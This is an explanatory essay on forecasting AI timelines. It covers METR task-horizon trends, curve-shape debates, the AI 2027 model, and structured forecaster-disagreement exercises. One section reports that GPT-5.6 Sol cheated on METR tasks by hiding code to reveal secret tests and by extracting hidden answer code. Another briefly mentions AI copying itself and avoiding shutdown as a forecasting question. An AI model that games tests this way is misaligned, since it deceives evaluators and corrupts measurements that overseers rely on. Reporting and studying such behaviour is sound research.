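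Forecasters who care about actual jobs also correct for the difference between METR's self-contained tasks and ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, which would add 1 to 1.6 doublings, or four to seven months at the 131-day rate. The correction could be much larger for other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision, which adds around two years. These delays assume the gap stays the same size. If it grows, progress on actual jobs is slower than METR's trend.

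### Straight lines and bending ones

So far, each doubling of task length has taken as long as the last. METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data can't determine the level at which the curve would flatten.

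METR's data counts against a hyperbola, but it can't yet distinguish an exponential from a curve that bends slightly. The re-analysis fitted four curves to METR's newer data, which starts in 2023: an exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa replied that the full record back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or something slightly faster. When the re-analysis's author added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, though none fitted a visible kink in the trend well.

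A small change to the formula shows how much a bend matters. Suppose the first doubling takes T days and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With T at 131 days and r at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The one-month horizon then arrives in April 2027, only two months earlier than on the straight trend. The one-work-year horizon moves from autumn 2028 to January 2028, and the 125-year horizon moves from spring 2031 to November 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the one-month horizon moves only to late summer 2027, but the 125-year horizon moves to 2036.

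So two forecasters who both set the task-length threshold at a month hardly need to argue about the curve, but if they both set it at a century, the curve may account for most of their disagreement.

When r is below 1, the total time can never exceed T / (1 − r), however many doublings the threshold requires. In the example that limit is 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks something like this must eventually happen. In his AXRP interview, he argues that an AI better than the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. He also thinks long tasks share many skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that can do a 100-year task would need to learn little more to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute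 tasks to five-minute tasks takes many separate skills.

The argument supports an upward bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. The argument also depends on what a very long horizon means. Kwa points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Nobody has specified whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

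### The AI Futures model and titotal's critique

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 gave a 45% chance to faster-than-exponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the first case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, as in the example above. Lifland has said he split the weight because, although faster growth seemed right to him, it had little evidence behind it and many people disagreed.

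In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique, pointing out that the curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, whatever horizon it starts from. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026. The 10% figure largely determined that date, yet the forecast used a single value for it, with no uncertainty range.

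titotal also fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. On a graph of the past the two were almost impossible to tell apart, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With a separate story to justify each curve, titotal drew six in all, and they put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. More parameters wouldn't help, in titotal's view, because 11 points can't pin down even three.

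One of those curves used the median settings of Lifland's co-author Nikola Jurkovic and reached an 80% horizon of six weeks by mid-2026. METR had measured about 3 hours for Mythos Preview that spring, so the curve was far too steep. This counts against the version of the upward bend that did most to make 2027 look likely, but it doesn't refute every version.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of the critique. It argued that nobody understands the future of AI as well as physicists understand the things they model, and that the only alternative to a model is unaided intuition, which does worse than intuition informed by a model. This is a reasonable defence of building a model, but it doesn't help choose the shape of the curve. Lifland had conceded in an earlier discussion that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust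 the forecast, and that he had probably tuned them somewhat towards what he already believed.

By the end of the year the group had rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up research less in the years before that point. They kept the faster-than-exponential curve, and Lifland became more confident in it. He now gives it a probability of about 90%, though with a wide range for how sharply it bends.

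In the new model, horizons also grow with the logarithm of effective compute rather than with calendar time, and each doubling needs a fixed fraction of the logarithmic increase that the last one needed. Lifland made the change because a slowdown in investment and hiring would slow the trend, while automated research could speed it up. If effective compute grows steadily, the model gives the same results as the formula above. If chip supply tightens around 2028, as some compute forecasts suggest, the same curve gives later dates.

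To set the fraction, Lifland first judged how much harder it is to move between various task lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He then gave some weight to fitting past data. Not looking at the implications first was a sensible precaution against choosing the fraction for the date it produces, but the fraction is still a judgement. Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are the shape of the curve and the wide disagreement about how capable an automated coder has to be.

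Kwa has shown that changing this fraction alone can move the model's first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. One user who set it to 1, which makes growth exponential in effective compute, got 2042, more than a decade later than the table's date for 125 years of work at 131 days per doubling. Much of the difference probably comes from the model's slower projected growth in compute and staff and its stricter standard of success. The table's dates for distant thresholds depend on the inputs to AI research continuing to grow as they have since 2023.

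### Where the measurements stop

New measurements should show the shape of the curve, but METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and none is longer than 30 hours.

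Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the pace of 2019–2025 implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Models reached about that level sooner than expected. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and by May METR had added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The tests can establish little in this range, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In June, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic setup. For example, it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The dates below start from the end of June 2026 and use the 131-day doubling time.

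| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40) | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval 13–11,400) | End of 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Already passed | Mid-2027 at the latest |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Because that judgment relied partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as an independent test of the trend.

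The middle row has the worst problem, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR's usual rule avoids that, but it treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, though it could presumably have done some of them honestly. Two forecasters who bet on METR's chart would have to agree beforehand on how to count cheating attempts, because the choice between the first row and the last moves the work-year date by more than a year and a half.

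### The Epoch index as a second slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index can keep measuring progress after METR's tasks run out. At METR's three doubling times, the horizon doubles 4.1, 2.8 or 1.9 times a year. The index is rising by 15 points a year, so one doubling corresponds to about 4, 5 or 8 points. Forecasters can't use the index to determine which of these is right, because its points have no equivalent in hours of human work, but they can use it to see whether progress has changed pace.

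If horizon growth sped up by the factor of 1.9 from METR's November study of Anthropic, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, and horizons would reach a work-year in mid-2027 instead of autumn 2028. With the lower estimate of 1.4, they would reach it around the end of 2027. An error in this factor could therefore move the date by months. Nobody has shown that growth on the index and growth in horizons speed up together.

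Plotting horizons against the index would also test whether the trend bends upward. If the trend is exponential and the index rises steadily, each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of index points, about 5.4 at the 131-day rate. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, that number falls to about 3.5 after four doublings. By then, a horizon that started at 12 hours would be nearly 200 hours. To see the difference, METR would need accurately timed tasks several times longer than any it has now.

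### How much of the spread these choices explain

If the trend is extended from Opus 4.6, the horizon reaches a work-month in early 2027 at the earliest. The latest date that still assumes exponential growth is the end of 2035. It combines every slow option: 196 days per doubling, a threshold of 125 work-years, 80% success, and horizons three times shorter on real work. Together, these require 18.3 doublings. The threshold makes the most difference. Raising it from a work-month to 125 work-years adds nearly four years at the 131-day rate and almost six at the 196-day rate.

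That range easily covers the three AI Futures colleagues' August medians for the Automated Coder. It doesn't reach Lifland's and Halstead's 90% dates or the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for AGI, the earliest of which is 2047. The slow options would give 2047 only if the horizon took about 14 months to double on average, more than twice as long as it has taken since 2019.

A date in the 2040s therefore requires more than a cautious reading of METR's numbers. A forecaster who gives one either expects growth to slow well below its historical rate, perhaps because compute becomes scarce, or doubts that success on METR's kind of task, at any length, would amount to doing the job.

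## How to find the assumption on which two forecasters part

A forecaster may give a late date because they expect the curves to slow or because they doubt that the curves measure the right thing, and the date alone doesn't show which. Two forecasters could argue at length about chip supply even if neither would change their date by much if the other turned out to be right. It is more efficient to compare their forecasts step by step and find where they diverge. Forecasters made four serious attempts at this between 2023 and 2025, and none ended in agreement.

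### The procedure

The two forecasters first agree on the wording of one outcome, so that both are forecasting the same event. Then they exchange full probability distributions, because comparing only medians can hide a much larger disagreement about late dates, as it did for the three AI Futures colleagues.

Next, each forecaster writes a median scenario describing what AI can and can't do each year until the outcome arrives. This often reveals beliefs that don't match any model parameter, such as a hunch that AI will stay unreliable at some everyday task.

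Then they swap parameters. Suppose Anna and Ben both use the task-length formula from the previous section. Anna thinks a horizon of one work-month is enough and expects horizons to double every 131 days. Ben requires a horizon of 125 work-years and expects a doubling every 196 days.

| Threshold | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (Anna) | 131 days (Anna) | Mid-2027 |
| One work-month (Anna) | 196 days (Ben) | Early 2028 |
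| 125 work-years (Ben) | 131 days (Anna) | Spring 2031 |
| 125 work-years (Ben) | 196 days (Ben) | Autumn 2033 |

If Anna adopts only Ben's doubling time, her date moves by about eight months. If she adopts only his threshold, it moves by almost four years. Adopting both moves it by more than six, because slower doubling adds more time when more doublings are needed. They should therefore also try the swap starting from Ben's forecast, where replacing his threshold with hers removes 5.6 of the 6.3 years between them. Most of the gap comes from the threshold either way, so they can stop arguing about the doubling time.

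Finally, they look at any remaining gap between their forecasts. Two people can agree on every parameter and still give different dates because one of them doubts the model itself.

It also helps to pick a future result that might change their minds, then ask each person how likely it is and what they would forecast if it happened. If Anna and Ben disagree only about how likely the result is, they disagree about the trend, and they can settle that by waiting. If they think it equally likely but would draw different conclusions from it, they have different relevance assumptions, meaning beliefs about how far a measured trend is evidence for the outcome. They may also agree about what the result would show but still make very different forecasts afterward, because they started with different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing it.

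### Three forecasters and one question

In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue from 2023, Habryka brought Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil together to debate when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, although each had already spent hundreds of hours on the subject.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from compute models. They disagreed mostly about the compute requirement, which Kokotajlo put a few orders of magnitude lower. He no longer trusted comparisons with the human brain and expected training mainly on short tasks, with a little practice on long ones, to be enough.

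This mattered a lot because of what they called the compute overhang. In 2023, companies could still scale up quickly by buying more of the chips already available, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before that slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A modest disagreement about the requirement therefore moved a lot of probability from the slow period into the fast one. Cotra remarked that the gap between her 25% and his 50% was one bit of evidence, which is easy to come by and hard to argue about.

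Erdil disagreed with Cotra about the compute model itself. He said he would more or less agree with her forecast if he took the model as given, but he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would conclude it had captured most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to this kind of AI and expected it to take much longer.

Most of the 27-year gap between Erdil's median and Cotra's came from his confidence in the model. Suppose Cotra's distribution gave an 80% chance by 2063. At half weight, it would contribute 40 percentage points to Erdil's forecast, so the other half would need to add only 10 points to put his median at 2063. Cotra objected that compute deserved more than even odds because it was the only approach that had come anywhere near predicting when AI would get interesting. Erdil replied that they could easily be missing something important, even if any particular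 thing he could name was unlikely to be it.

Erdil's one candidate was transfer, the ability to get good quickly at a kind of task one has never practised. Cotra also doubted that transfer would improve much within a few years, but she thought companies could do without it by training AI directly on AI research. The group considered a hypothetical AI that had practised on platform and adventure games and then played a first-person shooter decently after an hour. Such an AI would have brought Erdil close to Cotra's view and Cotra close to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider transfer a crux because he expected rapid progress with or without it.

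They also argued about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil thought a forecaster should extend a timeline in proportion to its length, and that Kokotajlo had not extended his enough. Kokotajlo answered that this correction suits forecasts made by imagining a series of steps. He argued that nobody halves the slope of the steady growth in chip performance to allow for surprises. This is close to a disagreement about relevance, because it concerns how much anyone can infer from a smooth curve about an event that no one has seen.

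At the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario leading to superintelligent AGI in late 2026, and the participants each estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 at every stage.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some games well on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
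| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The percentages are easier to compare as odds. Between the start and stage 4, the odds rise 9-fold for Kokotajlo, 12-fold for Cotra and about 7-fold for Erdil. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the forecaster thought the four stages were if AGI was coming by 2027 than if it wasn't. These ratios are similar, but the starting odds are much further apart. Kokotajlo's are about 16 times Erdil's at the start and would be 21 times Erdil's by stage 4. Erdil reads the evidence up to that point much as the others do but starts from a lower prior, which counts against relevance as the main source of their disagreement.

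At stage 5 Erdil's odds jump 44-fold, while the others' only double. He had taken the stage's description to mean an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI company. He said that if it could automate the research but not the company's other work, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. So relevance does matter here, because the forecasters disagree about whether an AI that can do AI research can do most other things too.

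These were quick estimates, and Erdil correctly warned that the stages were too vague to judge. A few years later, Kokotajlo commented that the world had roughly reached stage 4. Erdil said he must have imagined something more impressive when he wrote 30%, because he didn't think superintelligent AGI was that likely in the next few years. He thought progress had been faster than he expected in 2023, but not by enough to justify the increase he had promised.

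Comments the three wrote in 2025 are better evidence, because they concern real events. Cotra had shortened her timelines considerably because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants, and there still wasn't one she would use. If that had arrived too, she wrote, she would have agreed with Kokotajlo. He hardly saw the lack of one as evidence against an early date, because he had never expected a useful assistant until a year or two before superintelligence.

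Erdil found that progress in mathematics and revenue growth had been two or three times as fast as he had expected, but he shortened his median only from 40 years to 30. He gave more weight to agency and coherence over long tasks, which were roughly on trend. All three forecasters were looking at much the same products and scores but weighted them very differently.

Kokotajlo reported that he and others had since repeated the exercise several times, and that participants got more out of writing their median scenarios than discussing them. He and Erdil also found a more precise question over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, wanted to know when AI could replace the engineers he would need to run most of his experiments. By his account, he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. After 4 years, whoever's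 forecast looked worse would move towards the other's view.

### Eight weeks of argument about risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more elaborate attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute made in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The study concerned the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Because it was not about dates, it bears on timelines only indirectly.

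Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters, and all had previously put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of this concerned group.

Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. They also debated online, and the sceptics questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

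All this work changed the forecasts very little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, so the collaboration itself probably caused only part of the change.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups didn't understand each other. That looks unlikely, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did, though people can summarize an argument well without understanding it deeply.

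Another possible explanation was that they expected different things in the next few years. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best of those due to resolve by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Better questions may exist, but the group had two months and a strong incentive to find them.

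Over the longer term, both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive, but they disagreed about when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Some sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people. Others thought AI would lack physical abilities, or that people would decide not to deploy it widely.

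The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

The clearest example of different relevance assumptions was a question about alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about the problem would accept that it had been solved in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues note as a weakness that experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution counted. Some sceptics may have doubted the judges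 more than the importance of a solution.

Even a large event can mean different things to different forecasters. The concerned group gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070. Every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest estimate in the concerned group. Yet across both groups, ten participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

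### A workshop and a joint statement

The next attempt dealt directly with the period when AI does most AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed-door workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held over a day and a half in July 2025. People from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI could automate its own development.

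Participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation proceeds.

Each cluster could also explain evidence that seemed to go against it. At the time, the best models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress would see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would catch up quickly once developers improved that software.

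When AI automated more research tasks, people who expected fast progress thought this would speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Their opponents could reply that companies were automating the easiest tasks first, the ones that are simple to describe and check, so rapid progress on them would only mean that companies reached the next obstacle sooner.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to settle the dispute in advance. That may be too pessimistic, because each of these explanations implies a prediction. If poor software is the problem, scores on computer use should rise quickly after it improves. If companies are only automating easy tasks, automation of the harder ones should lag well behind as the easy ones run out. But nobody had agreed how long to wait before giving up an explanation. The published report also contains no individual forecasts from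 before or after the discussion, so it is hard to tell how firmly people held these views or whether anyone changed their mind.

Three people at the workshop were Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They took part in an effort there to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when it failed. Carlini then drafted a statement of what they had in common, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan also helped to revise. Eli, Thomas and colleagues, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published it in November 2025. They agreed on the following predictions:

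- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to handle simple chores reliably, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI, which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, will probably not arrive before 2029.
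- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a "normal technology" if companies built and deployed it within a decade. The *AI 2027* team accepted the third prediction only narrowly. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

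Their main remaining disagreement was about what benchmark success would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some research benchmarks as important evidence of how close automation is. They also disagree about whether something outside the lab, such as a lack of real-world data, would hold back AI that automates research. All of them expected benchmark scores to rise quickly, yet their forecasts for the job market were decades apart. This is more direct support than any other exercise gives for the claim that the dispute is about how relevant benchmarks are to real work.

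However, the statement makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Several of its predictions are only that something is possible, or that nobody would be very surprised by it. People who gave an event a 20% chance and an 80% chance could both sign that. Apart from the three medians, the group had not exchanged distributions.

The agreement also did not last. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI, which is similar to strong AGI, roughly even odds of arriving before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. They would find it hard to sign the third prediction now. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved their dates, the two sides now have the strong near-term disagreement they could not find in 2025, which may have been missing then simply because even the earliest median was about five years away.

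### Relevance and its rivals

The case that forecasters disagree about relevance is strongest for those who expect the same measurements. Erdil would have accepted roughly Cotra's date if he had trusted the compute model, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the same benchmark results as the *AI 2027* team. The three forecasters' comments in 2025 also support this explanation. But in the one exercise that recorded step-by-step updates on a timeline question, the starting probabilities differed much more than the likelihood ratios did, at least until AI took over most of the research.

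Priors about radical change are therefore the most serious rival explanation. Erdil said he was generally wary of arguments that lead to wild conclusions. He applied this wariness more strongly to a second question in the dialogue, about when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy, than to the question about remote work. Kokotajlo thought models and debates were a better guide than such wariness. The sceptics in the risk study were similarly wary, since many expected the world to keep changing slowly even after very capable AI arrived.

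It is hard to tell whether a forecaster doubts a curve's relevance or just has a low prior on radical change, because anyone who thinks radical change is unlikely has a reason to distrust a model that predicts it. One way to find out is to ask about a less dramatic outcome that the same curve predicts. A forecaster whose only objection is a low prior on radical change should accept that prediction, while one who doubts the curve's relevance should doubt it too.

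Erdil looks more like the second type. He expected that more compute would make AI much more useful and that a single company would earn perhaps $30 billion a year within a decade, but not that this would transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor look more like the first, since they doubt that even superhuman scores on a coding benchmark would mean AI could start replacing software engineers.

Different definitions explain less of the disagreement here than they do in public debate. In the 2023 dialogue, everyone forecast the same outcome, and the longest median was still ten times the shortest. Forecasters can still differ over definitions when they interpret the evidence, though, as Erdil's reading of stage 5 showed. These differences can also remain after forecasters agree on a written definition. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of an AI and its environment together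 and don't think anyone can build it purely in a lab, so they might not count a system that the *AI 2027* team would.

The two groups in the risk study clearly differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments, but it is less clear that this caused their disagreement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument, while a sceptic can point to the past. The institute has left open whether the difference would appear in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

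Forecasters can use measured trends to predict progress up to the point where AI automates research, so theory seems less important for those timelines. After that point they have to rely on argument, and how much they trust theory probably matters much more.

The choice of participants affects all four results. The institute deliberately chose people whose views were far apart, so its study can't show how much ordinary forecasters would converge. The CSET workshop and the joint statement are not independent, because one grew out of the other. Kokotajlo also took part in both the statement and the 2023 dialogue.

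People also adopt the judgements of those around them. In the risk study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its peers would change their minds. Cotra wrote in 2025 that she was largely deferring to her social circle on whether the lack of useful assistants mattered. Some assumptions about which evidence matters may therefore be much less independent than the number of people holding them suggests.

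Disagreement about relevance is probably the main reason forecasters who accept the same curves give different dates. But for someone like Erdil, priors about radical change seem to matter about as much, and a benchmark result would do little to change those. The evidence for this conclusion is thin and comes mostly from what a few people said about their own reasoning.

A test is most likely to settle a disagreement when both sides already accept that the result would matter. The joint statement includes at least one such case, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to stop self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, but Eli and colleagues quote them as admitting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

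## How to choose a question whose answer would move both sides

Most things that two timeline forecasters could agree to measure would barely change either one's forecast. They can estimate how much a test would change their forecasts before running it. Each writes down how likely a given result would be if their own side were right and if the other side were right, and Bayes' rule then gives how much that result should change their forecast.

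### What a result should do to a forecast

Suppose A and B disagree about whether AI will automate its own research within a few years (the fast view) or only after decades (the slow view), and they ignore the possibilities in between. A gives the fast view a probability of 80%, and B gives it 20%. They consider a trial in which AI agents attempt a set of real research projects. Both think the agents would succeed with probability 0.6 if the fast view is true and 0.2 if the slow view is true.

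Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, where 80% is 4 to 1 and 20% is 1 to 4:

odds after = odds before × P(result if fast) / P(result if slow)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a success it is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, so A's odds rise to 12 to 1 and B's to 3 to 4. For a failure it is 0.4 / 0.8, so both forecasters halve their odds.

| What happens | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 80% | 20% | 60 |
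| Success | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| Failure | 67% | 11% | 56 |
| Success in three independent trials | 99% | 87% | 12 |
| Success, but B thinks it equally likely either way | 92% | 20% | 72 |

The gap between A's and B's probabilities narrows whichever way the trial comes out, but A's odds stay 16 times B's because each result multiplies both by the same number. After three successes, B is at 87% and A is at 99%. The difference matters much less by then, since most people would make the same plans at either probability.

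In the last row, B thinks the agents would do equally well under either view, perhaps because the projects are tidier than real research. B's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so B stays at 20% while A moves to 92%. B has applied the rule correctly, though A may feel that B is ignoring the evidence. A relevance assumption is a belief about this ratio, and repeating the trial can't correct it. After three successes the gap would have grown from 72 points to 79. A and B would do better to argue before the trial about why the agents might succeed in a slow world.

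People find likelihoods hard to state directly, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants in their study of AI risk for conditional forecasts. Their example is Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. Her forecast for the other case follows by arithmetic:

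(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

If 15.7% looks wrong to Alice, she has to change one of her other answers. Her likelihood ratio is the odds at 28% divided by the odds at 20%, about 1.6. Such questions also need careful wording. New AI regulation might itself reduce risk, but governments might pass it only because something alarming had happened. To choose a test, forecasters need estimates that reflect everything they would learn about the world from the event, as well as its direct effect.

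Three successes in a row are also unlikely, with a chance of only 22% even if the fast view is true. Allowing for failures, the person who was wrong would need about ten independent trials of this strength, on average, to reach 90% confidence in the other view. If the likelihoods were 0.9 and 0.1, they would need about two. A and B should therefore focus on finding one or two strong questions.

A long list of weak questions provides even less evidence if the answers are related. One new model can raise scores on three benchmarks at once, and those three results would provide little more evidence than one. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how strongly the questions in its risk study are correlated, so nobody can simply add up their effects.

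### Measuring what a question is worth

A question with a high likelihood ratio is still of little use if the event it asks about is very unlikely. In the risk study, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate 13-fold, from 0.1% to 1.3%, if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the later one much larger. But the same sceptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, so by far the most likely result was that they wouldn't happen and forecasters would learn little.

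Value of information (VOI) takes this into account. It is the amount by which a forecaster expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the forecast on the main question, q is the probability that the answer to the test question is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty:

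H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

A forecaster's uncertainty, H(p), is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Dividing VOI by H(p) gives the share of that uncertainty the answer would remove, which makes it easier to compare people who start from very different forecasts. The research trial would remove about 11% of A's uncertainty and 12% of B's.

A question can have a high VOI for both people and still push them apart, so Rosenberg and colleagues also use value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. They measure disagreement by how much each would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's view if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, this comes to

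D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b))]

which is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds. Then

VOD = D now − [c × D after yes + (1 − c) × D after no]

where c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A gives the trial a 52% chance of success and B gives it 28%, so c is 39%. The trial would remove about 11% of their disagreement. A negative VOD means that they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

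Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an almost perfect question. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

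An older measure puts more weight on whether people would draw the same conclusion from an answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) ask a panel for its forecasts if the answer is yes and if it is no. They divide the difference between the two average forecasts by the typical spread of opinion within each case. This "Evidence Ratio" is high when an answer would change the average forecast a lot and leave the panel in close agreement. It leaves out how likely each answer is, so a question about a very improbable event can still score well.

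Karger and colleagues illustrate a good question with invented numbers. In their example, AI has an even chance of scoring over 70% on a coding benchmark by 2030. The chance of world growth above 15% in some year by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. A high score would multiply the odds of such growth by only about 2.2, but a low score would cut them by about 70%. On average, the answer would remove about 14% of the uncertainty about whether such growth will happen, which makes the question slightly more informative than A and B's trial. Their example of a bad question is whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

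### Which questions scored best

The risk study applied VOI and VOD to more than 30 questions. The table gives the median share of uncertainty removed for each group, and the median share of disagreement removed between a concerned participant and a sceptic.

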